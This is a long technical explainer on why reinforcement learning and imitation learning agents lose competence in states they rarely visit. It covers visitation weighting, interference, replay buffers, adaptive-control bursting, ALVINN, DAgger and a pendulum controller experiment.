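# How reinforcement learning agents lose competence in states they rarely visit

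## Why an agent's success narrows what it learns from

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its situation and takes an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward, that scores the result. The agent usually produces its own training data by acting, so its current behaviour determines which situations the data contain. In supervised learning, by contrast, people assemble labelled examples before training starts, and the examples stay the same however well the model does. As a reinforcement learning agent becomes good at its task, it stops meeting most of the situations in which it used to fail, and further training can then erase what it learned about them.

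### The loop

The state is everything about the situation that the agent's decision can depend on at one moment, such as the angles and speeds of a walking robot's joints. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent receives from some moment on while following the policy, with the reward at each later step multiplied by one more factor of γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1. Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates the return that will follow from a state, or a Q-function, which estimates the return that will follow from taking a given action in a state. An agent with a good Q-function can act greedily, which means picking the action with the highest value. An agent that always acts greedily discovers little, so most agents also explore, most commonly by taking a random action with some small probability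 ε.

Agents in this family usually learn from each step more than once. They keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions (a state, the action, the reward and the next state), and update on random batches drawn from it. In the standard version, a full buffer discards its oldest transitions to make room for new ones. *The Effects of Memory Replay in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Zou, 2017) describes this version step by step.

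An agent's policy picks actions, the actions determine which states occur, and the data from those states change the policy. The data can therefore shift even if the environment stays the same. One reason, according to *A Study of Continual Learning Methods for Q-Learning* (Bagus and Gepperth, 2022), is that exploration usually decreases during training, which changes the mix of states and actions. This shift can lead to what *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) calls endogenous forgetting, in which the learning algorithm shifts its own effective data while the underlying task stays fixed. Forgetting is exogenous when someone gives a model a new task and training on it damages performance on the old one. The paper studies language models, but the distinction applies to any agent whose policy affects its training data.

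### Frequency acts as a weight

To say how far the data have narrowed, one needs a measure of where a policy spends its time. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, use the discounted state visitation distribution:

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here P(s_t = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t when it follows the policy from its usual starting point. The factor γ^t discounts later visits, and 1 − γ makes the shares of all states add up to one. A settled policy's common region consists of the states the agent visits routinely under it, and its rare region consists of the states the agent seldom or never visits.

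Training uses these shares as weights. A value function typically learns by reducing a squared error averaged over the data:

L = Σ d(s) × (target(s) − estimate(s))²

With a replay buffer, which mixes data from several recent policies, each state's error is weighted by the state's share of the buffer, so errors in rare states still add little to the loss. Suppose an agent meets a hazard once in a million steps and misjudges its value by 10 units. That error adds 10² / 1,000,000 = 0.0001 to the loss. An error of 0.01 across the commonly visited states adds just as much, so eliminating that small error reduces the loss as much as correcting the large mistake about the hazard.

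Methods that adjust the policy directly weight states the same way, because their gradient is a sum over states with each term multiplied by d(s). Kakade and Langford considered this the fundamental problem with such methods, because the objective is "insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states", even where the agent needs that improvement to do well. In their two-state example, the agent starts out spending 80% of its time in state i and 20% in state j. Learning at i makes it loop back to i more often, which makes visits to j rarer and slows learning there. The share of time in j fell from 0.2 to as low as one in ten million, and average reward stayed flat for a long time. This agent had a separate parameter for every state-action pair, so updates at i could not overwrite anything about j, and learning at j slowed only because the agent rarely visited it.

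Random exploration does little to fix this. In another of Kakade and Langford's examples, the agent starts at one end of a chain of 50 states, the goal is at the other end, and two of the agent's three actions lead backwards. An agent that acts at random needs about 10^15 steps to reach the goal. For the same reason, random exploration seldom takes an agent with a good policy into states far from its usual path. If a hazard lies five specific wrong moves away, and the agent has four actions and explores with ε = 0.1, the chance that exploration produces those five moves in a row is 0.025^5, or about one in a hundred million. If ε is lowered to 0.01, as it is in many training schedules, the chance falls to about one in ten trillion.

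### Why neglect turns into loss

Starvation by itself does not change what the agent has already learned. If the agent keeps its values in a table, an update changes only the entry for the state and action just experienced, as Bagus and Gepperth note, whereas an update to a neural network modifies all its trainable parameters. Neural networks are an example of function approximation, which represents values or policies with a model whose parameters are shared across states. Problems with more than a modest number of states need it, because an agent cannot see every possible camera image, for example, and must generalise from those it has seen. The drawback is interference, in which training on one state changes the output for another.

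An agent with two weights, w = (w₁, w₂), is enough to show the effect. It estimates a state's value by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The common state has features (1, 0) and a true value of 1. The rare state, which is dangerous, has features (0.5, 1) and a true value of −1. Early in training, the agent visits both states and learns weights that fit them exactly, w = (1, −1.5). Its estimate is then 1 for the common state and 0.5 × 1 − 1.5 = −1 for the rare state.

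As the agent improves, it earns more from the common state, so the target there rises to 3. It has also become good at avoiding danger, so all its new data come from the common state. Each update changes the weights in proportion to the features of the state in the data. The common state's features are (1, 0), so w₁ rises to 3 while w₂ stays the same. The rare state's estimated value is now 0.5 × 3 − 1.5 = 0. The estimate has drifted from bad to neutral, even though the danger hasn't changed and the agent has had no new experience of it. When the common target reaches 5, the estimate for the rare state rises to +1, so the agent rates a dangerous state as good.

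When the common state's target is 3, the weights (3, −2.5) fit both states exactly, and even occasional data from the rare state would eventually produce them. But only data from the rare state can change w₂. If that data makes up a fraction p of the total, the correction takes roughly 1/p times as long as the drift. In a table, each state has its own weight, so the rare state's entry would have stayed at −1 throughout.

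The direction of the drift depends on the features. If the rare state's first feature had been −0.5, the same improvement would have made the danger look worse than it is. But when a hazard resembles ordinary situations, as black ice resembles a wet road, we would expect the agent's rising confidence about those situations to extend to the hazard.

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, derived the general form of this update. To a first approximation, the vector of all Q-values changes in one step by

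α K D (target − Q)

where α is the step size, D holds the share of each state and action in the data, and K records how strongly a change at one entry carries over to another. In the linear example, K between the common and the rare state is 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0.5, so half of every change carries over. For a pair that is missing from the data, D is zero and its own error has no influence at all. Only generalisation from other entries moves its value. In a deep network K itself changes during training, so the drift need not follow a straight line as it does here.

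Liu, White and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning*, use the word interference only for changes that do harm, and call it catastrophic when it causes significant forgetting. In their small test, Two-Rooms, the agent should move up and to the right in one room and down and to the left in the other, and it can observe which room it is in. Each agent trained in the first room for 10,000 steps, enough for a nearly optimal policy, then in the second for 70,000, far longer than necessary, before returning to the first. An agent with hand-designed features that were not shared between the rooms suffered no interference between them. Of two agents with deep Q-networks (neural networks that estimate the Q-function), one never recovered the optimal policy, and the other relearned the first room more slowly than an agent starting from scratch.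 The experimenters moved the agents between rooms, so the forgetting was exogenous. Because all three agents visited the rooms in the same order, the test isolates the role of shared features.

In larger networks, a single update can change the agent's preferred action in many states. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often the greedy action changes in agents that play Atari video games. In a typical run, one update on 32 transitions changed it in about 10% of all states. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, the median guess was 1,000. Late in training, after the score had stopped changing, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states. This churn dropped sharply when a linear model replaced the deep network, but it stayed high when the researchers froze the data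 distribution, so shifting data cannot be its main cause. Training a deep network continually disturbs its outputs, whatever the data, and hardly anything corrects them in states the agent rarely visits, while fresh data keep correcting them in common states.

Churn also makes the agent try different actions, which can be useful, and some Atari agents learned well with ε set to zero. However, Schaul et al. suspect that churn mostly swaps actions of nearly equal value. If so, it would rarely take an agent into serious trouble.

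Interference and the data loop are worse together than apart. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, worked this out for an agent that faces two contexts, each with a different correct action, and shares one parameter between them. Write J₁ and J₂ for the probability of choosing correctly in each. Under their equations, J₂ changes at the rate

2 J₂²(1 − J₂)² − J₁(1 − J₁) J₂(1 − J₂)

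With J₁ = 0.5 and J₂ = 0.1, the result is 0.0162 − 0.0225, which is negative. The agent gets worse at the weaker skill while it practises the stronger one, although both contexts come up equally often. This happens because an agent that must find the right action by chance before it earns a reward learns at a rate proportional to J(1 − J). An agent that receives the right answer from a teacher learns at a rate proportional to 1 − J, so at J = 0.01 its learning signal is a hundred times stronger. Using separate parameters for the two contexts eliminated the region of decline, and using a teacher eliminated the long plateaus. An agent can therefore get little useful practice at a skill even in a common state, if its policy has almost stopped choosing the action that works.

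### What a replay buffer can hold

A replay buffer lets an agent keep practising old situations, so guides such as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) present it as a protection against forgetting. It does protect against forgetting moderately rare situations, but it usually contains no examples of very rare ones. If an event has a one in ten million chance of occurring at each step, independently of other steps, a buffer of the last million transitions contains 0.1 such events on average. The probability that it contains at least one is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 9.5%. The agent therefore trains with no record of the event about 90.5% of the time, and each such gap lasts ten million steps on average.

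A buffer ten times as large would contain the event about 63% of the time. For a 95% chance, it would need to hold about 30 million transitions. Even then, the agent makes only limited use of a stored transition. If it draws 32 transitions at random after each step, it uses each one about 32 times before the buffer discards it. An event that lasts a hundred steps adds a hundred transitions, which helps while they are stored, but the buffer discards them all at nearly the same time.

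The event rate can also change as the agent learns. If the agent learns to avoid whatever leads up to the event and makes it ten times rarer, the chance of finding one in the buffer falls from 9.5% to 1%. *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) describes this effect in physical machines. As learning succeeds, the buffer fills with thousands of almost identical transitions, such as a gripper hovering over an object in nearly the same pose, while failed grasps and unusual contacts become rarer and eventually disappear from the buffer.

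### Four conditions that look alike

If an agent never enters a region of the state space, observers can't see what it would do there. Its score doesn't show this either. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) stress in *Forgetting is Everywhere* that a learner can lose relevant knowledge with no immediate change in performance. Developers can test the agent by starting it in the region. Competence there means the return or success rate from such a start, however rarely the agent would get there by itself. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe several ways to create such starts: let the agent take a few random actions before returning control to it, begin from a position that a human player reached, or begin halfway through another agent's run. If the developers have kept earlier versions of the agent, running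 the same test on them shows whether the agent was ever competent in the region.

| Condition | Earlier version, started in the region | Present version, started in the region | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Fails | Fails | Experience of the region |
| Learned, then overwritten | Succeeds | Fails | Old data in training, or limits on how far the model may change |
| Still known, but the present policy does not go there | Succeeds | Succeeds | None needed unless training continues |
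| No weight in the objective | Either | Either | Different rewards or starting states |

The last row concerns the goal of training, so it can be true alongside any of the others. If the best policy from the usual starting point never enters a region, then every way of behaving in that region earns the same score, and even perfect optimisation does not favour good behaviour there. Collecting more data with the same policy and the same rewards will not change that. Kakade and Langford proposed starting the agent from a more uniform spread of states and scoring it on those. They also recognised that a model of limited capacity that does best on the uniform spread may do poorly from the real starting point.

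The situation in one of the rows can turn into the situation in another. If an agent no longer visits a region it still knows how to handle, it will keep that ability if its developers stop training. If they continue, its new data will include nothing from the region, and interference can erase the ability, as happened to a pendulum controller that lost one of its two solutions. Sparse records can also mislead, because an ability gained and lost between two saved versions looks like one the agent never had.

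### Does competence in unvisited states matter?

Losing competence in states an agent rarely visits is arguably not a problem. People want an agent to earn return, and states it never visits contribute nothing to that return. A model has limited capacity, so it seems sensible to use it on situations that occur. Chess players likewise study positions that arise in games and ignore random arrangements of the pieces. On this view, a skilled agent naturally visits a narrow range of states, and it is reasonable for it to forget the rest.

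The argument holds for a frozen agent in a closed, unchanging environment, where the visit rate really is zero. Few machines work under those conditions. Gusts of wind, sensor faults and other people's mistakes put an agent into states it would never have chosen, and events that are rare per step can still happen often when an agent takes many steps. A controller that makes ten decisions a second takes ten million steps in less than twelve days. A fleet of a thousand would meet a one-in-ten-million event about every 17 minutes.

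Conditions also change after training, and even a very small change can sharply reduce an agent's performance. Witty and colleagues trained an agent on a version of the Atari game Amidar, in which the player earns points by walking along every line segment of a grid. They then started the agent in its usual position with one segment already filled in. This left slightly less work to do, but the exact state could never occur in training, and the agent's reward fell by a factor of ten. Nobody had searched for a weak spot in this case, but an adversary would. Weighting states by frequency is wrong against an adversary, who can choose the state in which the agent is weakest. Practice in a wider range of states may help even with situations outside that range. *Explore-Go* (2024) argues that a policy trained on few states can come to rely on accidental regularities, such as a background colour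 that always goes with the same correct action, and that more variety makes this less likely.

Continued training is the biggest problem for the objection because the agent can no longer be assumed to stay away from danger. An agent avoids a dangerous state because it estimates that state's value as low, and interference can change that estimate. In the two-parameter example, the estimate rose from −1 to +1 without a single visit. A greedy agent would then choose the dangerous state over any alternative it valued at less than 1. The error can spread before that happens because Q-learning computes each state's value partly from the estimates for the states that follow it, so states leading to the danger also begin to look better. When the agent visits the dangerous state, the new data lower the estimate, the agent avoids the state again, and data about it become scarce again. This cycle would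 explain why a Q-learning agent can fall, learn to avoid falling, and later fall again.

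## Two early cases: adaptive controllers and the ALVINN road-following network

Control engineers saw a similar cycle in the 1980s, in systems with no neural network and sometimes only two adjustable numbers. Their controllers worked well for long periods, suddenly lost control, recovered, and after another quiet period lost control again.

### Controllers that learn while they work

A controller acts on a system that engineers call the plant, such as a furnace, an aircraft or a chemical reactor. To design the controller, engineers need to know how the plant responds to its inputs, but that response may be unknown or may change as parts wear. An adaptive controller estimates the response from the plant's recent behaviour and always acts as if its latest estimate were correct.

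The usual model is linear. It predicts the output y at step k as φᵀθ, where φ is a list of recent inputs and outputs and θ is a list of unknown parameters. (The notation φᵀθ means: multiply each entry of φ by its parameter and add the results.) After each measurement, the estimate θ̂ changes in proportion to the prediction error. Hovd and Bitmead, in *Directional Leakage and Parameter Drift*, derive the standard form:

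θ̂_k = θ̂_{k−1} + φ_{k−1} (y_k − φᵀ_{k−1} θ̂_{k−1}) / (c + φᵀ_{k−1} φ_{k−1})

The positive constant c limits the size of the step. Each correction moves the estimate along φ and in no other direction, so a single measurement can fix only one combination of the parameters. To find them all, the estimator needs signals that vary. Control theorists call the exact requirement persistent excitation: there must be a window length T and a number α > 0 such that, for every starting time t,

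∫ φ(τ) φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ αI, integrated from t to t + T

where I is the identity matrix. In words, take any direction v of length one in the space of parameters. The integral of (φᵀv)² over every window must be at least α, so no combination of parameters ever goes without data for longer than T. A signal made of m sine waves is generally enough to estimate 2m parameters.

This requirement conflicts with the controller's job. People want the output to hold still, and when it does, φ stops varying.

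### From a steady output to a burst

In a simple example, a plant's next output is 0.5y + 0.5u, where y is the current output and u is the input, and the target output is 1. The controller doesn't know the two coefficients, so it uses estimates p̂ and q̂ and chooses u = (1 − p̂y)/q̂, which makes the predicted next output 1. If both estimates are correct and a disturbance pushes the output to 1.1, the controller brings it back to 1 in a single step.

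The output and input then both stay at 1, and φ stays at (1, 1). Any two estimates that add up to 1 predict the output perfectly, so 0.8 and 0.2 do as well as 0.5 and 0.5. The integral above is zero in the direction that raises p̂ and lowers q̂ by the same amount, so persistent excitation fails.

Noise can now move the estimates. Suppose c = 1 and a sensor error makes the controller record the output as 1.02 while the input is 1.00. If the next prediction is off by 0.02, the update raises p̂ by 0.0067 and q̂ by 0.0066. Later data soon correct the sum of the estimates, because a wrong sum causes prediction errors, but hardly anything corrects their difference, which has grown by 0.00013. About 4,600 such steps in the same direction would take the estimates from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2.

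Random errors take longer to move an estimate far, since many of their steps cancel. But an influence that the model omits can push the estimate steadily in one direction. Åström analyses such a case in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, where the omitted influence is a constant disturbance to the plant. With a disturbance of 0.9 and a target of 1, the output settles exactly on target, but the estimate of a parameter whose true value is 1.5 settles at 2.4.

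In the two-parameter plant, the drift eventually makes the controller amplify deviations from the target. As long as the estimates add up to 1, each step multiplies any deviation by 1 − 0.5/q̂. This factor is 0 when q̂ = 0.5, −1 when q̂ = 0.25, and −1.5 when q̂ = 0.2, so deviations grow once q̂ falls below 0.25. Nobody watching the output would notice the problem until something disturbed the output. The table shows what happens after a disturbance pushes the output to 1.1, with the estimates at 0.8 and 0.2 and the estimator still running.

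| Step | Output y | Input u | p̂ | q̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 2.27 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1.56 | −0.73 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 1.66 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 1.05 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 0.99 | | | |

This is a burst. The swings grow for three steps, but they also correct the estimates. φ is (0.85, 2.27) at step 1 and (1.56, −0.73) at step 2, and because these directions are very different, two updates bring the estimates most of the way back to 0.5 and 0.5. The output then settles, φ returns to (1, 1), and the estimates can start to drift again.

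*Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) identified this pattern in several widely used estimation algorithms. Hovd and Bitmead reproduced the drift in simulation. In one test, the controller had to estimate five parameters while following a signal made of two sine waves, which provides enough information to estimate only four. The estimates drifted over two million steps, yet the controller tracked the signal about as well as a version whose estimates didn't drift. Its tracking performance therefore didn't reveal the drift, just as the scores of the agents in the previous section didn't reveal their loss of competence in states they don't visit.

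Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proved that in the worst case, bursts don't shrink as disturbances get smaller. For a wide class of estimators and any disturbance, however small, some input signals produce errors at least as large as the signal's peak size times the distance from the true parameters to the farthest values the designer allows. A smaller disturbance can do the same damage if the signals are small enough and the quiet period is long enough. Tsakalis traces the problem to the goal of minimising prediction error, rather than to any particular update rule, and calls the estimator "blind" to drift that causes no such error.

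Some bursts have a different cause. Åström shows that parameter noise alone in a controller can produce occasional large excursions, even in a simple linear system.

### What the remedies cost

The obvious remedy is to add a probing signal to the input so that the signals stay informative. In the two-parameter plant with correct estimates, alternately adding 0.1 to the input and subtracting 0.1 from it makes φ span two independent directions, but the output then swings by 5% around its target for as long as the probing continues. A plant operator may not accept that swing, and in many applications the designer has little control over the inputs.

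A dead zone stops the updates whenever the prediction error is below a threshold, so that noise alone cannot move the estimates. The designer must know roughly how large the disturbances are, and the estimator stops improving once its errors are small. Tsakalis tested a dead zone in a simulation that alternated between long periods of small signals with a disturbance and short periods of a larger target with no disturbance. The dead zone greatly reduced the bursts, but the typical error grew, and the error peaked at close to 2 when the target was 1.

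Leakage constantly pulls the parameters towards reference values chosen in advance. If the pull is strong enough, it prevents bursts, but the reference values are rarely correct, so control gets worse even in ordinary conditions. Leakage can also cause forgetting. In controllers with separate parameters for each operating region, the parameters for a region the plant has left slide back to their reference values. Hovd and Bitmead therefore apply leakage only in directions where recent data carry no information. In their simulations, this stopped the drift without biasing the directions that the data did determine. However, the parameters in the remaining directions still move to their reference values, so they are only as accurate as those values.

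Projection confines the estimates to a range that the designer believes contains the true values. It prevents drift out of the range but not within it. In Tsakalis's simulation, the allowed range included values that made the loop unstable, and bursts kept occurring at the start of each stretch with the larger target. Sanei and French compared projection and the dead zone mathematically for simple plants, and found that the dead zone has the better worst case if the designer can bound the disturbance but knows little about the parameters.

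One remedy Tsakalis tested gives the controller a permanent memory. A second estimator tracks which parameter values are consistent with all the measurements so far, and the main estimator must stay within that set. Data from the first burst ruled out most of the dangerous values, so later drift could not go far. When the simulation began with the larger target, there was no large early burst, and the set stayed much bigger. The method needs a reliable bound on the disturbance, and its guarantee applies only to plants that don't change. Tsakalis expected bursts to return in plants that do.

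### ALVINN and the straight road

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a neural network that steered the Navlab, a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) describes how it learned to drive in about five minutes. The network took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and had five hidden units and 30 output units for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. While a person drove at about 4 miles per hour, the network trained on the current image, with the person's steering as the correct answer.

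ALVINN used imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning. It received no reward, and a person steered throughout training, so the network didn't choose its own data. But the data were still narrow because the driver was skilled. Pomerleau saw two problems. A competent driver stays near the middle of the road, so the training data don't show how to steer back from the edge, although the network's own small errors will take it there. And if training includes a long straight stretch, the network receives many nearly identical images in a row, loses its ability to handle curves, and learns to steer straight ahead whatever the image.

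To address the first problem, Pomerleau had the computer shift and rotate each image to make 14 extra copies, showing the road as it would look if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointing up to 6 degrees off course. A simple geometric model calculated the steering that would bring the van back to the point the driver was aiming for. The network could therefore train on recoveries while the van stayed in its lane.

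A buffer of 200 images addressed the second problem. In each cycle, the original image and its 14 copies replaced 15 old ones, and the network then made one training pass over all 200. Each new image replaced an old one with a similar steering direction, so on a straight road, new straight-ahead images mostly replaced old straight-ahead images, and the images of curves stayed in the buffer. About 50 cycles were enough to train the network.

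The 1990 paper presents forgetting as a problem to design around and doesn't measure it. Pomerleau measured it in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992). He trained three networks on the same 150-metre stretch of bicycle path, which ended in a long right turn, then tested them on a different 100-metre stretch with a straight part and turns both ways. The network trained only on live images soon ran off the right-hand side. The network trained with altered copies but no buffer kept the van on the path, with an average offset of 28.9 cm to the right of centre and a standard deviation of 62.7 cm. The network trained with both had an average offset of 2.7 cm and a standard deviation of 14.8 cm.

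All three networks trained on the same number of images, so the differences came from their mix. The comparison is strong evidence that the last turn dominated what the first network learned. It's weaker evidence that the network forgot how to drive straight, because Pomerleau didn't test whether it could before the turn. The comparison also rests on one drive per network.

Pomerleau needed several attempts to find a good rule for discarding images. Discarding the oldest would fill the buffer with images of whatever the van had just been doing, and discarding at random only slows this down. He next tried discarding the images on which the network made the smallest errors, to keep the difficult ones. But the driver sometimes steered wrongly for a moment, and those images stayed in the buffer until the network learned to copy the mistake. The method in his earlier paper, *Efficient Training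 of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, avoids this by discarding ten low-error images and five random ones per cycle. In his thesis, Pomerleau settles on a rule that keeps the average steering direction in the buffer as close to straight ahead as possible.

Another option is to change the network. In *Preventing unlearning during online training of feedforward networks*, Weaver, Baird and Polycarpou (1998) penalised networks when training on one part of the input range changed their output elsewhere. In simulation, the networks' error fell faster than with ordinary training.

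### Variety in steering was not enough

ALVINN's buffer preserved variety only in steering direction. On a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, the network learned to drive well in one direction, but when the van came back the other way, it swerved from side to side. Pomerleau examined the hidden units and found that the network had learned only weak detectors for the road and relied mainly on the ditch, which was now on the left. The buffer could not prevent this because every image in it had the ditch on the same side. The network had never learned to drive that road without the ditch on its right, so the failure was not a case of forgetting.

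Guardrails and passing cars caused similar trouble on highways. In *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, Pomerleau (1992) notes that a four-minute training run contains few passing cars, if any. One network, trained on a road with grass along its left side, estimated the vehicle's position from the size of the green patch. Its steering error more than doubled on images in which a guardrail hid the grass. Pomerleau doubted that longer training would help, because the grass is a reliable guide for many miles and misleads only in rare places such as bridges. This is an example of the frequency weighting described in the previous section. Errors on bridges are too rare to outweigh the benefit of relying on grass everywhere else.

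The remedy was again to create the missing data artificially. The computer added or removed artificial objects in three out of four image presentations, mostly near the edges of the view, where guardrails and cars appear. Adding random speckle had made steering worse, because it hid the thin lane markings but left the large grass patch visible. With artificial objects, the network steered about as well on guardrail images as on the rest. Its best highway run was 21.2 miles, compared with 4.0 miles for a network trained without them. The run ended when the road changed width, which the artificial objects did not imitate.

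### Learning to recover

ALVINN's first problem, that good driving contains no examples of recovery, turned out to be general. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that ordinary imitation can produce errors that grow with the square of the task's length. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose a learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in states the expert visits. One mistake takes it into unfamiliar states, where in the worst case it does everything wrong until the end. A mistake at the first of T steps then costs T steps, a mistake at the second costs T − 1, and so on, so the expected number of bad steps is at most

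ε (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε T(T + 1)/2

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, a learner that never recovers from a mistake would expect about 5 bad steps, while one that recovers immediately would expect only εT = 0.1. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the first figure and doubles the second. This quadratic growth is a worst case, and it may never occur in an environment where errors are easy to correct, but it explains why a low error rate on the expert's data is poor evidence that a learner can drive. It also explains why ALVINN's altered images were so useful, since they taught the network to return to familiar states before one error led to the next.

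Altering images requires a good model of how the view changes. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Testa and colleagues (2016) instead took some of these images from real cameras mounted to the left and right of the central one, and adjusted the steering command for each. Many tasks don't allow this. Ross and Bagnell proposed letting the learner take over from the expert gradually during training, so that it encounters the results of its own mistakes while the expert is still partly in control. They tested this on a racing game and on Mario Bros.

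Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced dataset aggregation (DAgger), which became the standard method. DAgger first trains a policy on an expert's demonstrations. The policy then acts, and the expert supplies the correct action for each state the policy reaches, including those it reached by mistake. DAgger adds these labelled states to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the process. Under the method's assumptions, this finds a policy that performs well in the states it reaches itself, not only in those the expert reached. DAgger did better than earlier approaches on two imitation tasks and a sequence-labelling benchmark.

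DAgger addresses both of Pomerleau's problems because it collects examples of recovery and discards nothing. Its main drawback is that the expert has to judge situations the learner got into. With a real car, the learner may also have to get close to a ditch before the expert can label the view from there. Because the new data come from the learner's own driving, each round adds fewer examples of recovery as the learner improves and makes fewer mistakes. The old examples remain in the collection, but if all rounds are the same size, those from the first round make up only 5% of the data after twenty rounds. The data still contain no examples of hazards that neither the expert nor any version of the learner has met.

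## A pendulum controller that forgets one of its two solutions

Unlike DAgger's collection or ALVINN's buffer, a standard replay buffer discards its oldest data regardless of what they contain. In *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control*, De Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2018) examined how this affects a controller that has already learned its task. Their main test was a simulated pendulum. Its state consists of two numbers, its angle and speed of rotation, so they could plot the controller's action in every state, including states the controller no longer visits.

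### The task and the learner

The pendulum starts hanging down, and the controller has to balance it upright. The motor is too weak to lift it in one go, so the controller must swing it to one side and then use the momentum to carry it up the other. The pendulum can go up clockwise or anticlockwise, and both ways earn the same reward. The action is the motor voltage, from −3 to 3 volts. At each step, the controller loses points if the pendulum is away from upright, if it is moving, and if the controller applies voltage.

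The learning method was deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains two neural networks. One network, the critic, is a Q-function. The other, the actor, is the policy π, which outputs a voltage for each state. For each stored transition, the critic reduces the square of its temporal-difference error,

δ = r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)) − Q(s, a)

This is the gap between the critic's estimate for the action taken and a better-informed estimate, which adds the reward r that followed to the discounted value of the next state s′. The actor's parameters θ then change in proportion to

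∂Q/∂a × ∂π/∂θ

In each state, the actor changes its voltage in the direction that increases the critic's estimate. It therefore depends on the slope of that estimate with respect to voltage. If the slope has the wrong sign, the actor learns to change the voltage in the wrong direction.

The controller made 50 decisions a second, so each four-second episode produced 200 transitions. The buffer of 10,000 transitions held the latest 50 episodes. To explore, the controller added random noise to the voltage. Because rough movements wear out real machines, the researchers gradually reduced the noise to 10% of its original strength by episode 500. They ran each setting 50 times and scored it on a scale where a random controller scores 0 and a near-optimal one, calculated from the pendulum's equations, scores 1.

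### The policy at episodes 100, 390 and 507

The researchers plotted the actor and critic of one run at three moments. At episode 100, the controller could swing the pendulum up and balance it in both directions, though it already favoured one. The noise was still at about 80% of its original strength, so the buffer covered much of the range of states and actions.

Over the next 300 episodes, the controller kept using its favoured direction while the noise shrank. By episode 390, the buffer held only transitions from about episode 340 onward, and these clustered around one path. Training on them refined the favoured swing, but interference erased the controller's ability to swing up the other way. Because the earlier version could do this, the later version's failure is direct evidence of overwriting.

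A controller that always swings the same way doesn't need the other direction. But the two directions are equally good, so a small change in their estimated values can reverse the controller's preference. In this run, the preference reversed several times in quick succession, and by episode 507 the controller could no longer balance the pendulum.

De Bruin and colleagues give two reasons for the collapse. When the controller changes direction, the contents of a small buffer change quickly, which can destabilise training by itself. The controller also enters states where the critic has had no recent training, but the actor still follows the critic's slope. Suppose that in one such state the true value of action a is 5 + 2a, where a ranges from −1 to 1, so the actor should raise the voltage. If the critic's estimate has drifted to 5 − a, it is still right at a = 0, but its slope has the wrong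 sign. Every update then lowers the voltage, and the actor gets worse at the swing it is now trying to use.

The researchers chose these snapshots from a single run to illustrate the problem, but the average score over all runs also fell as exploration shrank when the agent used the buffer of recent transitions. An agent that kept its entire history, up to 400,000 transitions, reliably found a near-optimal policy. That agent also replayed transitions with large errors more often, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the improvement came from keeping old data.

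### Changing only the data

If a lack of variety caused the collapse, adding variety alone should prevent it. To test this, the researchers kept the first-in-first-out buffer but altered a fraction of the transitions before storing them. In some runs, they replaced the state with a random one and let the policy choose an action there. In others, they kept the state and replaced the action with a random one. The simulator then calculated the next state and reward, so the synthetic transitions were as accurate as the real ones.

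Both kinds of change made learning on the pendulum much more stable. The researchers tried buffers of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 transitions (5, 50 and 500 episodes), and stability improved most with the smaller ones. This fits the explanation, since a large buffer still contains older and more varied data. With the added variety, the agent also needed more training to find a good policy. The experiment provides much stronger evidence than the snapshots do that narrow data cause the instability, but it doesn't show that every failed run forgot a swing direction first.

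A practical remedy has to use real transitions, which grow old, so the researchers left some synthetic transitions in the buffer for much longer than usual. On the pendulum, old data about random states did no harm. Old data did harm only when the data paired random actions with states that an earlier policy used to visit.

The need for variety also depends on the learning algorithm. A deep Q-network that chose among 15 fixed voltages on the same pendulum seemed to do worse when the researchers added synthetic data. It only has to value the best action highest in the states it visits, and its estimates for the other actions can be wrong as long as they stay lower. Learning accurate values everywhere used up training and capacity that it needed for picking the best action. DDPG gained more from the variety because it needs the correct slope of value with respect to action.

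### A task where recent data work better

In the second task, a steel ball rolls along a track above four electromagnets, and the controller adjusts the currents to bring it to a fixed point 35 mm from its start. The state is again position and speed. The results reversed on this task, and a buffer of the latest 10,000 transitions beat every method that kept older data. Adding random states lowered performance significantly, while a well-chosen share of random actions helped slightly.

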